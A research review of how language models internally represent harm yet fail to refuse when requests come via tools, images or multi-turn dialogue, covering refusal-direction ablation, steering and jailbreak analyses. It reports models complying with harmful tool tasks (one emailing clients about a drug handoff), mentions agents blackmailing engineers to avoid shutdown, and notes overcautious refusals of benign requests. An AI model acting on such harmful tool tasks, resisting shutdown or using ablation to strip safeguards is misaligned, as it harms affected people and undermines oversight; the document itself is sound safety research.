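# Internal recognition of harm without refusal in agentic, image and multi-turn requests

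## The question and the tools used to study it

Companies train large language models to refuse requests that would help someone do harm, mostly using text conversations. But language models now also run software tools, look at images and hold long conversations, and in those settings they fairly often carry out requests that they refuse in a plain chat. The drop in refusals between plain chat and one of these other settings is the transfer gap. Recent studies, most of them from 2025 and 2026, have examined what happens inside the model in these cases, and in particular whether its internal state still marks the request as harmful.

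The evidence comes from activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes its input. Here, a model "recognises" harm if its activations can be used to distinguish harmful requests from benign ones, which may not amount to understanding. Reading activations requires access to the model's internals, so most of the experiments use open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters. These models are weaker than the best commercial ones.

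A model that refuses a harmful request typed as a question may still fulfil a request with the same goal in another form. For example, a model might refuse to tell someone how to get hold of a neighbour's medical records, which they have no right to see. The same person could instead ask a model working in a clinic, with a tool that looks up patients, to pull the file under the neighbour's name and send it to a given address. They could photograph the neighbour's appointment card and write only "get me everything on this person" underneath. Or they could spread the request over a conversation, asking how records offices check a caller's identity, then what a spouse would have to say, then for a script for tomorrow's phone call.

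Researchers build their test sets on this pattern. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote each request in three forms: a chat message, a tool task, and a tool task with added pressure. The available tools included one for patient records. Of the harmful requests that their five models refused in chat, between 10 and 52 percent ended in an unsafe call in the tool task without added pressure. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) tests models on nearly 8,000 image-question pairs, once with tools and once without, so a single request can combine images and tools. In multi-turn requests, harm can be split across turns so that each message looks fairly innocent alone, as Husieva and Alvarez (2026) explain in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*. It then isn't obvious which message a researcher should examine.

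Machine-learning researchers call an input out of distribution when it differs from the examples in the training data. Here the difference is in the form of the request. Refusal training may well have covered medical privacy in chats without ever including a lookup call that contains a patient's name. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report that nearly all of the harmlessness training for Anthropic's Claude 4 models consisted of chats without tool calls. They hold this gap largely responsible for a related problem, in which models acting as agents in fictional scenarios blackmailed engineers to avoid a shutdown. Adding tool definitions to the training chats reduced the problem substantially, even though the tools were of no use for the requests in those chats. Safety data with images has a similar gap. *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* (2026) describes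 the existing multimodal safety datasets as single-turn and adds 11,270 dialogues with several images each.

The boundary of the training distribution therefore moves from one model generation to the next, and the description "unlike the chats used in refusal training" holds for many current models but may not hold for future ones. The idea that this difference causes the gap is also a hypothesis. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) measured the gap in eight open models in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, but could not determine whether it came from pretraining, instruction tuning, safety training, tool-use training or some interaction among them.

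### Four ways refusal can fail

For a model to refuse a harmful request, it must represent the request in a way that reflects its harmfulness, that representation must favour refusal, and this must affect what the model does next. Rodríguez and colleagues identify possible failures at each step. There are four if a lost representation is counted separately from a faint one.

The model's activations may not represent the harm. A model shown the appointment card might process it as a picture of some text and never connect it with a stranger's private file. Its activations would then look the same as they do for a harmless task.

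The model may represent the harm more weakly than it does for the typed question, so that its internal state shifts toward "harmful" but not far enough to trigger a refusal.

Alternatively, the model may register the harm as strongly as ever but have a higher threshold for refusal. A model given tools and instructions to be efficient could require much stronger signs of harm before it refuses.

Finally, a model may register the harm, and even refuse in writing, but still act on the request. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports models that refuse in text and call the tool anyway, so a written refusal doesn't show that the call wasn't made. Registering harm doesn't always prevent a harmful answer in text-only requests either. *SafeDepth* (2026), a study of models that skip some of their layers to save computation, found that harmful intent could be read with high accuracy from a middle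 layer. Yet 62 of 200 harmful prompts were on the dangerous side of the internal measure a few layers later and still led to harmful answers.

How to fix the gap depends on its cause. If the model's representation of harm has degraded, the model needs more or better safety data, but if the representation is intact and the model fails to use it, the fix is to change how later computation reads it. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), which tests models on requests in encoded text, makes this point and adds that refusal rates alone cannot distinguish the two cases. The paper tried to distinguish them with an internal measurement but withdrew the attempt because the measurement didn't meet the paper's own standard.

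### Reading and editing activations

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token, it keeps a vector of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Many experiments examine the vector for the last input token, just before the model writes its first output token. This is called the decision position because anything the model has computed about the request must be available around there to affect how the reply begins.

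A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on these vectors. It predicts a label, such as harmful or benign, from a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector.

The difference-in-means direction does a similar job with less machinery. Run the model on many harmful and many benign requests, average the vectors in each group, subtract one average from the other and scale the result to length one:

$$\hat r = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{benign}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{benign}} \rVert}$$

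The projection of a new request's vector $x$ onto this direction is the dot product $s(x) = x \cdot \hat r$. It reduces the thousands of numbers in $x$ to one score for how far the request lies towards the harmful side.

AUROC measures how well such a score separates harmful requests from benign ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

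Probes, projections and AUROC show that information is readable from a model's activations, but not whether the model uses it. To test this, researchers change the activations while the model runs and observe whether its behaviour changes.

Ablation removes a direction by subtracting each vector's component along that direction: $x' = x - s(x)\,\hat r$. Researchers also ablate individual neurons by fixing their output at zero or at an average value. If ablating a direction makes refusals vanish, the model was relying on that direction or on something linked to it.

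Steering adds a multiple of the direction, $x' = x + \alpha \hat r$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. If $\alpha$ is too large, the model tends to produce gibberish, so a steering result means little without a check on output quality.

Activation patching copies internal values from one run of a model into another. For example, a researcher can take the score a request had in chat and write it into the run where the same request arrives as a tool task. If the model then refuses, the drop in score was at least part of the reason it hadn't refused the tool task before.

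A two-dimensional example shows the arithmetic. Let the harmful average be (4, 3) and the benign average (1, −1). Their difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so $\hat r$ = (0.6, 0.8). A chat request whose vector is (4, 2) scores 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 4. Ablation turns it into (1.6, −1.2), which scores 0. Suppose the same request in a tool task has the vector (0.5, 1.5) and scores 1.5. Patching in the chat score means adding 2.5 times $\hat r$, giving (2, 3.5). That vector also scores 4, but it differs from the chat vector (4, 2) because patching changes only the component along $\hat r$. The unchanged part of the tool-task vector may explain why a patch fails to restore refusal.

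Researchers use the term "refusal direction" for two different things, which causes a good deal of confusion. Some compute it by contrasting harmful with benign requests, assuming that the model refuses the harmful ones and answers the benign ones. Others contrast harmful requests that the model refused with harmful requests that it answered. Gupta and colleagues use the first method and compared its results with those of the second. In their five models, the two directions had cosine similarities between 0.69 and 0.86, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle, so they overlap heavily but are not the same. Rodríguez and colleagues call the first a harm direction and the second a refusal direction.

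### Two results from text chat

Nearly all of this work starts from an experiment on ordinary chat requests. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged activations separately over 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, then computed a difference-in-means vector at every layer for each template token that follows the user's instruction. From these candidates, they used separate validation prompts to select the vector that best removed refusal when ablated and produced refusal when added, with little other change to the model's behaviour.

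Ablating that single direction at every layer and every token sharply reduced refusals on 100 harmful instructions. Llama 3 8B had declined to write a defamatory article about a US president's supposed heroin addiction, but wrote it after the ablation. Adding the direction at one layer made models refuse harmless instructions. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous. Arditi and colleagues then made the ablation permanent by editing the model's weights, which requires no further training and no examples of harmful answers.

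The effect was less uniform than the title suggests. On one benchmark of harmful requests, the edited Llama 2 70B complied 63 percent of the time with no system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation) and 4 percent of the time with its default one. The system prompt made little difference in the Qwen models. So even within text chat, the surrounding context could change how much refusal depended on this direction.

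It is also unclear what the direction represents. The model refuses the harmful prompts used to compute it and answers the harmless ones, so the resulting vector could encode "this is harmful", "I am about to refuse", or a blend of the two. The difference hardly matters for explaining refusal in chat, but it is central to the transfer gap, where the request is harmful and the model does not refuse.

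Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished a model's internal representation of harmfulness from its representation of refusal. Software wraps each user message in a chat template, which adds a few marker tokens that close the user's turn and open the model's. When Zhao and colleagues deleted the markers after the message but left the instruction unchanged, models refused harmful instructions much less often. This suggested that refusal forms at those markers, after the model has read the whole request.

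They therefore compared two positions: the last token of the instruction and the last token of the entire input, including markers. To separate harm from refusal, they used cases where the model erred by accepting harmful instructions or refusing harmless ones. At each position, they computed one cluster from refused harmful instructions and another from accepted harmless ones, then checked which cluster the errors fell into. At the last instruction token, accepted harmful instructions fell into the harmful cluster and refused harmless ones into the harmless cluster. At the last marker, each error instead grouped with the requests that got the same response. This suggests that the model encodes harm first and forms the refusal over the next few tokens, and that encoding harm doesn't always lead to refusal.

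Clustering shows only a correlation, so Zhao and colleagues turned to steering. They took a harmfulness direction from the last instruction token and a refusal direction from the markers. Steering along either one made models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone could not distinguish them. The researchers therefore appended a question to each request, asking the model to answer "Certainly" if the prompt could cause harm and "No" otherwise. A request that the model treats as harmful should then produce the agreeable word, and a harmless one the word that sounds like a refusal. For a request about making a cake, the model normally answers "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". When presenting the work, Zhao and colleagues noted that the two directions had a cosine similarity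 of only about 0.1 in Llama 2, which makes them nearly perpendicular.

When Zhao and colleagues summarized their work on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that answering "No" is not refusing, because a model that really refused would decline to answer the question at all. They largely agreed, replying that "refusal direction" is a functional name and that the direction may act in a rather shallow way, by eliciting words that carry the meaning of refusal. This seems important for the rest of this report, because if the direction found in chat mostly produces certain words, there is no strong reason to expect it to prevent a tool call, which contains no such words.

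The same experiments gave the first good evidence that a model can recognize a request as harmful without refusing it. For some jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safety training, the refusal signal dropped while the harm signal stayed large. Zhao and colleagues' Latent Guard, a detector that uses only the harm signal, correctly classified 75 percent of persuasion-style jailbreaks in Qwen2, compared with 17.8 percent for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to spot unsafe content. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions also left the harm signal largely unchanged. But these experiments covered only text chat, on Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.

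### More than one direction

Later work still separates harm from refusal but no longer treats refusal as a single direction in activation space. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by optimisation instead of averaging. They started from a random vector and adjusted it until adding it caused refusal and ablating it removed refusal without changing harmless answers. They found cones of such directions, with up to five dimensions, in which any combination of the cone's edges with non-negative weights also controls refusal. They also found that perpendicular directions can interfere with each other, because later layers mix what earlier layers keep separate. Several refusal directions still proved independent under a stricter test, which requires that intervening on one direction leave the other undisturbed.

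*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 categories of refusal, ranging from hate speech and help with crime to incomplete questions and requests that treat the model as a person. Each category gave a different direction, and the cosine similarity between directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. Steering along any of the 11 had much the same effect, raising refusals of both harmful and benign requests, and the choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal. The choice mattered more for ablation. In Qwen 7B, removing the direction built from a general set of safety refusals flipped 12.5 percent of the refused harmful prompts to non-refusal, while removing a direction averaged over all the categories flipped 87 percent. An ablation that has little effect may therefore have used too narrow a direction.

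Gupta and colleagues only partly reproduced the original 2024 result. Ablating their direction cut chat refusals from 68 to 33 percent in Command R 7B, and by less in Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 70B. It raised refusals from 78 to 94 percent in Qwen3 14B, and also raised them in Gemma 3 27B. Differences in method may explain some of this. Arditi and colleagues chose their vector by testing its effects, whereas Gupta and colleagues used the layer where the harmful and benign averages were furthest apart, which does not guarantee that ablating the direction will reduce refusals. In four of the five models, the resulting direction also failed the earlier study's check for side effects on harmless prompts.

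The measured similarity between the harm and refusal directions also depends on the layer. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) tracked both directions through Llama 3.1 8B and found them closely aligned in the middle layers and most distinct in the late ones. Two groups could therefore report a high and a low similarity for the same model and both be right. The paper also compared several jailbreaks in a late layer. A role-play prompt left the harm score high and lowered the refusal score, while semantic rewriting of the request did the opposite. Hiding the request in code lowered both scores to near those of benign prompts. Successful plain-text attacks on one model can thus involve different failures, and there's little reason to expect tools, images and long conversations to share a single one.

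Patching can address the narrower question of what information the refusal decision draws on. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, took 42 pairs of matched requests in the open model OLMo-3 and copied progressively larger parts of the model's moral representation from one member of a pair to the other. The more he copied, the more the model's moral judgement followed, but refusal changed no further once the copy included a single harm direction. About three-quarters of what drove refusal lay outside the moral representation. The sample is small and the full test covers one model (a related check on Llama suggested that its refusals draw on more of the moral content), but the result illustrates how a model could represent a good deal about why a request is wrong while its refusals depend on very little of it.

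### A worked example with scores and thresholds

In the rest of the argument, we can picture refusal as happening when a score reaches a threshold. This is a simplification, since refusal is probabilistic and involves several directions, but it makes the weaker signal and the higher threshold easy to compare.

Suppose a model refuses any request that scores above 2 on the harm direction. The medical-records request scores 4 in chat, so the model refuses it, but with tools available the model complies. The score may have fallen to 1.5 while the threshold stayed at 2, or the threshold may have risen to 5 while the score stayed at 4. Consistent with the first explanation, Gupta and colleagues found that the average score of harmful requests dropped with tools in four of five models. Consistent with the second, Rodríguez and colleagues found that requests needed a higher harm score to be refused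 in the tool setting.

To compute an AUROC the example needs company, so add two more harmful requests and three benign ones.

| Situation | Harmful scores | Benign scores | Threshold | Harmful requests refused | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4, 3, 1 | 1.5, 0, −1 | 2 | 2 of 3 | 0.89 |
| Tools, every score falls by 2.5 | 1.5, 0.5, −1.5 | −1, −2.5, −3.5 | 2 | 0 of 3 | 0.89 |
| Tools, threshold rises | 4, 3, 1 | 1.5, 0, −1 | 5 | 0 of 3 | 0.89 |
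| Tools, only harmful scores fall by 2.5 | 1.5, 0.5, −1.5 | 1.5, 0, −1 | 2 | 0 of 3 | 0.50 |

In chat there are nine ways to pair a harmful request with a benign one, and the harmful request scores higher in eight of them. The exception is the harmful request at 1 against the benign one at 1.5. Eight ninths is 0.89. Subtracting 2.5 from every score leaves each of the nine comparisons as it was, because for any constant $c$

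$$P\big(s_{\text{harmful}} + c > s_{\text{benign}} + c\big) = P\big(s_{\text{harmful}} > s_{\text{benign}}\big).$$

Refusal can collapse because every harm score falls by the same amount or because the refusal threshold rises. Neither change affects the AUROC, which depends only on how the scores are ranked. An AUROC of 0.89 for harm in tool tasks is therefore strong evidence against a missing representation, but it can't be used to tell whether the scores fell or the threshold rose.

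In the last row, by contrast, the harmful requests' scores have fallen relative to those of the benign ones, and the ranking drops to chance. The harm signal itself has weakened, and AUROC reflects this.

In the second row, every request's score falls by the same amount, so harmful requests remain as far from benign ones as in chat. If each score is measured from the benign average in its own format, the threshold is 2.5 higher and the second row becomes a version of the third. Whether the change counts as a weaker harm signal or a higher threshold therefore depends on where zero is set. An experiment that reports falling scores only for harmful requests cannot distinguish a fading harm signal from a general shift that tools cause in all scores. It needs the benign scores as well. Comparing refusal rates at equal scores helps to locate a threshold, but that comparison also depends on the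 choice of zero.

None of the rows covers the case in which the model recognizes harm but acts anyway. For example, the score could be 4 with a threshold of 2, and the model could write a proper refusal but still send the patient's file to the stranger. Only a record of the tool calls would show that it had sent the file.

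## Tool calls: harm stays readable while refusal falls

Giving a model tools can change what it does even when the request and the rules stay the same. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, ran two models through 1,500 generated scenarios about financial transactions, each with fixed safety rules. Both models always followed the rules when they could only write text, but with tools they broke them at rates of up to 85 percent. Adding tools changes several things at once, because the model reads a prompt about acting as an agent, sees descriptions of the tools, and gains the ability to act. Rodríguez and colleagues separated these changes, then checked whether the models' internal harm signal had changed along with their behaviour.

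### The tasks and the five conditions

They took their requests from *AgentHarm* (2024), a benchmark by Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues. It has 110 openly malicious tasks in 11 categories, including fraud, harassment and cybercrime, and variants in wording bring the total to 440. Each task needs two to eight tools, all of them harmless imitations. The search tool returns invented pages, and the email tool sends nothing. One task is to find someone on the dark web who makes fake passports and order one by email. Every harmful task also has a benign version on the same topic, which in this case is to find the UK consular office's website and report a lost passport by email.

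Rodríguez and colleagues ran these tasks on eight open-weight models: Qwen3 8B and 32B, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Gemma 4 12B and 31B, Ministral 3 8B, and gpt-oss-20b (B stands for billion parameters). Seven are dense models, which use all their neurons for every token, while gpt-oss-20b is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of them for each token.

Each request appeared in five conditions, with its own wording unchanged:

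- Plain chat has a generic system prompt and an instruction to answer in ordinary prose.
- The agent prompt describes the model as an autonomous assistant with tools, but supplies none.
- Two conditions make tools visible but still tell the model to answer in prose. The tools are seven general ones, such as sending email or transferring funds, plus those the task needs. In one of these conditions the system prompt urges the model to issue tool calls, and in the other it doesn't.
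- In the last condition, the model has the tools, the urging prompt and a direct instruction to carry out the task with them.

The researchers used three wordings of each instruction and sampled eight replies per wording.

### Refusal falls once the tools are visible

Percentage of harmful requests refused:

| Model | Plain chat | Agent prompt, no tools | Tools visible | Tools visible, prompt urges calls | Told to call tools |
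|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94 | 96 | 55 | 40 | 10 |
| Qwen3 32B | 97 | 97 | 81 | 73 | 30 |
| Qwen3 8B | 97 | 99 | 79 | 74 | 54 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89 | 97 | 72 | 64 | 61 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 95 | 92 | 86 | 79 | 67 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 73 | 81 | 64 | 54 | 45 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 100 | 98 | 89 | 83 | 79 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 94 | 94 | 87 | 85 | 78 |

Refusal fell in all eight models, by 84 percentage points in Llama 3.1 8B but only 16 in Gemma 4 12B. Refusal in chat was a poor predictor of refusal with tools, since Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 8B refused equally often in chat but differed by 24 points in the final condition. The agent prompt alone had no consistent effect, but making the tools visible consistently lowered refusal. With the urging prompt, 35 to 88 percent of the eventual fall had occurred by this point, even though the models were still told to reply in prose. Without the urging,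 the share was 23 to 62 percent.

In one request, a user asked for a safe hotel in Newcastle and for messages telling their clients where to meet for a drug handoff. In chat, Qwen3 32B declined to help with anything drug-related. When given tools, it searched for hotels, looked up the clients' addresses and emailed each of them about the handoff.

A smaller replication used 250 scenarios in which the user asks the model to pass on someone else's private information. Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate fell from 99.6 percent in chat to 0.4 percent with tools, and Qwen3 8B's fell from 86 percent to zero. The rate fell by only 8 to 11 percentage points in the Gemma models, and the change in gpt-oss-20b was too small to distinguish from noise.

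The researchers also changed how they scored replies at the same step where refusal first drops. In the two conditions without tools, a language model judged whether each reply was a refusal. Once tools were visible, the researchers checked whether the model had called a tool that the task needs. This change probably doesn't create the gap. If every reply without such a call counts as a refusal, whatever the reason, then the refusal rates with tools are too high and the true gap is larger.

 

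Llama 3.1 8B shows the largest fall in refusal, but also the least certain. Andriushchenko and colleagues had earlier tested the model on AgentHarm with tools, and it refused 94 percent of the harmful tasks, the same share it refused in plain chat in Rodríguez and colleagues' later experiment. The two groups used different system prompts, tool-call formats and ways of judging refusal, and Llama 3.1 models often failed to produce valid calls in the original format. When Rodríguez and colleagues let the models work over several steps, Llama 3.1 8B refused 32 percent of the time instead of 8 percent. It also completed the whole task in only 6 percent of the runs in which it called a harmful tool, compared with about half or more for the Qwen, Gemma and gpt-oss models. For Llama 3.1 70B, the two groups' refusal rates are much closer, at 70 and 61 percent. The size of the gap in a single model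 can thus depend heavily on how researchers set up the tools.

Visible tools also change how models respond to harmless questions. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked six models 500 simple questions, such as the capital of Australia, with and without a related tool that the question didn't require. Correct answers fell from 98.2 to 63.5 percent when the tool was available. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite could identify an anemometer without tools, but with a weather tool it replied that it could only provide weather information. Tools made models less forthcoming here, so it is unlikely that refusals fall on AgentHarm because tools make models more willing to help in general, and tools may instead change what the model treats as its job.

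### Harm is readable in both formats

Rodríguez and colleagues looked for the harm signal by computing one harm direction from chat inputs and another from tool inputs, each as a difference in means at the decision position. They never scored a request with a direction built from that request. They would have preferred to use refusal directions, but six of the eight models answered too few harmful requests in chat to average.

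The chat direction separated harmful from benign requests in the tool format with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.91. The tool direction did about as well on chat inputs, at 0.73 to 0.94. In four of the models, the chat direction separated tool inputs slightly better than the tool direction did. These results rule out the simplest explanation of the gap, that the model fails to represent the harm once tools are involved.

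This result is weaker evidence that the model judges the request to be harmful. The text of each request is the same in both formats, so a direction that responds to phrases like "dark web" or "fake passport" would also transfer. The problem is more obvious in the privacy replication, where the benign requests state outright that the message contains no private or confidential information. This may help explain why its AUROCs were all above 0.96.

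The chat and tool directions each work in both formats, but their cosine similarity was only 0.22 to 0.71. Noise can't account for the difference, because two directions computed from separate halves of the requests in one format had similarities of 0.94 to 0.99. In most of the models, the chat and tool directions also became less similar in later layers.

It may seem odd that a direction can be nearly perpendicular to another and still do much of the same work. Let $D$ be the distance between the harmful and benign averages in the tool format, and $\theta$ the angle between the two harm directions. Measured along the chat direction, those averages are $D\cos\theta$ apart. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve with spread $\sigma$ along that direction, then

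$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{D\cos\theta}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. What counts is the separation relative to the spread. In Llama 3.1 8B the cosine was 0.22, yet the chat direction reached 0.81 on tool inputs, against 0.89 for the tool direction. Invented distances show how this can happen. Let $D$ be 10. Along the tool direction, a separation of 10 with a spread of 5.7 gives 0.89. Along the chat direction the separation is only 2.2, but with a spread of 1.8 the AUROC is still 0.81. The chat direction picks up about a fifth of the difference between harmful and benign requests, and also much less of the unrelated variation.

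### Partly different neurons supply the signal

The directions might differ because different parts of the model supply the harm signal in each format. In every layer there is a block of neurons, and each neuron adds its own fixed vector $o_j$ to the residual stream, multiplied by the neuron's activation $a_j$. Its contribution to the harm score is therefore

$$s_j = a_j\,(o_j \cdot \hat r),$$

where $\hat r$ is a harm direction computed from both formats together. Rodríguez and colleagues took each neuron's average contribution on harmful requests and subtracted its average on benign ones. Since $o_j \cdot \hat r$ is the same in chat and with tools, any difference between formats comes from how active the neuron is.

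Within one format, two halves of the requests ranked the neurons in nearly the same order, with rank correlations of 0.96 to 0.98 in the dense models. Between formats, the correlation was only 0.11 to 0.45.

An ablation experiment tested whether these differences affect the harm score in the final layer. The researchers selected two groups of neurons from four late layers, one that contributed more with tools and one that contributed more in chat. They ablated each group by fixing its neurons at their average activation on benign requests, then measured the harm score on harmful requests not used in the selection. In all seven dense models, with groups of at least 800 neurons, ablating a format's own neurons lowered its harm score more than ablating the other group did. Ablating random neurons with similar overall contributions also had less effect. The pattern did not hold reliably in gpt-oss-20b,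 or for attention heads, the components that move information between tokens.

This is decent evidence that the model builds up the harm score in partly different ways for chat and tool inputs. It is less informative about refusal, because the experiment measured only the harm score, not whether the model refused. The result also follows partly from how the neurons were selected. Ablating neurons chosen because they add more to the harm score with tools should lower that score more on tool inputs, unless later layers compensate.

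### Refusal at equal harm scores

The main evidence for a higher refusal threshold with tools comes from comparing tool and chat requests with the same harm score. With tools, the refusal rate rose sharply around a certain score, and the models refused few requests below it and most above it. In chat, the refusal rate was high at nearly every score. Among the third of harmful requests with the lowest scores, it was 43 to 98 percentage points higher in chat than with tools. The difference was smaller among the highest-scoring third, though it shrank least in Llama 3.1 8B.

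Rodríguez and colleagues define the threshold as the score at which a model refuses half of the requests. The threshold was higher with tools than in chat for all eight models. In chat, however, five of the models refused more than half of the harmful requests at every score, so their chat thresholds lie below the lowest score of any harmful request, and the data don't show how far below.

The harm scores also fell. In the dense models, between 81 and 100 percent of requests scored lower with tools than in chat. To test whether tools affect harm in particular, the researchers compared this shift with the shifts along 400 random directions, each measured relative to its normal spread. The shift along the harm direction ranked between the 26th and 60th percentiles. Tools therefore change the model's whole internal state, and it moves along the harm direction about as much as it does along a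 typical direction. A later section takes up the harder question of whether an experiment can distinguish a shifted score from a shifted threshold.

Psychologists have long separated these two things in behaviour, using signal detection theory. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, apply it to refusals. Let $H$ be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, $F$ the share of safe requests that it refuses, and $z$ the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Then

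$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)].$$

$d'$ measures how well the model distinguishes harmful requests from safe ones, and $c$ is its threshold for refusing, so a lower $c$ means it refuses more readily. The researchers gave 13 models the same requests under different system prompts. Every model had a lower threshold with prompts that stressed refusing than with prompts that stressed answering. The prompts had a much smaller and less consistent effect on $d'$. This makes the threshold account more plausible, because it shows that a request's context can change how readily a model refuses without much changing how well it distinguishes harmful requests from safe ones. But the experiment varied system prompts, not tools, and the agent prompt had very little effect by itself in the AgentHarm experiment.

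The threshold for refusal can shift even if the model weighs harm the same way. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked models whether it would be wise to use a particular tool, such as a humidifier in a very dry room. Most models said yes less often than they should have. When the researchers reversed the question so that "No" meant using the tool, they found that four of the 16 models tested this way mainly preferred the word "No". Similarly, an instruction to call tools on AgentHarm may favour any reply in the form of a call, which would raise the measured threshold for refusal regardless of how the model assesses the harm.

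### Chat refusals caused by missing tools

AgentHarm requests call for actions that the model can't carry out in plain chat. For example, it can't email anyone, whether a passport forger or the consular office. It may therefore refuse some requests in chat because it lacks the tools rather than because they are harmful, which would make its refusal threshold in chat look lower than it is.

Rodríguez and colleagues anticipated part of this. They sorted chat refusals by the reasons given, and left out of their refusal rates any reply that cited only missing tools or access. They still counted replies that cited both harm and missing tools, and replies that gave no reason. Their appendix breaks down the replies to the benign twins in the same way. In plain chat, as percentages of all benign requests:

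| Model | Cites harm | Cites only missing tools | Gives no reason | All declined | Counted as refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 37.1 | 44.5 | 0.3 | 81.9 | 37.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 32.8 | 43.3 | 0.5 | 76.6 | 33.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 53.1 | 4.4 | 8.2 | 65.7 | 61.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 29.2 | 14.5 | 12.6 | 56.3 | 41.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 33.1 | 14.4 | 5.5 | 53.0 | 38.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.8 | 17.3 | 20.4 | 42.5 | 25.2 |
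| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.9 | 7.1 | 20.8 | 38.8 | 31.7 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 14.9 | 6.8 | 7.9 | 29.6 | 22.8 |

The models declined 30 to 82 percent of benign requests in chat, or 23 to 61 percent under the definition used for the harmful requests. These rates are high for harmless tasks. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that models with tools almost never refused the benign counterparts of harmful requests, although they tested mostly older models.

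Such a high baseline must affect the chat threshold. If a model already refuses a third of benign requests, a little harm is enough to raise its refusal rate to one half, and gpt-oss-20b already refuses more than half of benign requests. But missing tools are only one possible cause of the baseline. When a model refuses a benign request and cites harm, it is being overcautious, as the threshold account predicts for a model with a low threshold. Most of the counted refusals in gpt-oss-20b, the Gemma models and the Qwen models are of this kind.

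The Llama models are harder to interpret because they often refuse without giving a reason, and such a refusal could reflect missing tools or caution about harm. With the agent prompt, which mentions tools that aren't there, Llama 3.1 70B gave unexplained refusals to 60 percent of benign requests, up from 20 percent in plain chat. This suggests that missing tools can cause refusals that don't mention them. But both Llama models also refused most of the harmful requests in plain chat without giving a reason, so unexplained refusals may be their usual style.

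A strict test counts only the chat refusals that cite harm and compares them with all refusals when the model is told to call tools. Refusal is still higher in chat in seven of the eight models. The gap shrinks from 67 to 24 points in Qwen3 32B and from 84 to 19 in Llama 3.1 8B, and stays at 16 in Gemma 4 12B. In Llama 3.1 70B it reverses, with 18 percent in chat and 61 percent with tools. The test is biased against finding a gap, since it excludes genuine chat refusals that came without an explanation. Missing tools therefore can't fully explain the fall in refusal in most of these models, though they may well account for part of it.

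The higher threshold is less certain than the fall in refusal. The most useful missing number is how often the models refuse benign requests when they have tools, which the paper doesn't tabulate. In chat, Gemma 4 12B refuses 93.5 percent of harmful requests and 37.4 percent of benign ones, which gives a $d'$ of about 1.8. With tools, it refuses 78 percent of harmful requests. If it refuses fewer than about 14 percent of benign requests with tools, it discriminates better than in chat, and a higher threshold is enough to explain its lower refusal rate. For Qwen3 32B, the same calculation requires a benign refusal rate below about 0.5 percent. A higher rate would mean that its refusals also track harm less well with tools than in chat.

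Missing tools could also act inside the model to lower the threshold for refusal in chat. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared refusals on safety grounds with refusals to answer questions about things the model can't know, such as the phone number of a fictional person. The directions for the two had cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.79 in the layer where they were closest. Lacking a tool is slightly different from lacking knowledge, but if it acts on the same shared direction, a mildly harmful request in chat is pushed towards refusal by both its harm and its impossibility. Supplying the tools would remove the push from impossibility, which would look like a higher threshold for harm in the data.

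A better comparison would use chat requests that the model can fulfil by writing text. Andriushchenko and colleagues rewrote 76 of their tasks as such requests. GPT-4o refused 73 percent of the rewritten requests and 50 percent of the tool tasks, and three Claude 3 and 3.5 models showed gaps of about 7 points. So some gap remains when missing tools are not an issue, at least in models from 2024. Nobody measured harm scores in that experiment. Repeating the threshold analysis on the rewritten requests would be a fairly direct way to test how much of the low chat threshold is real.

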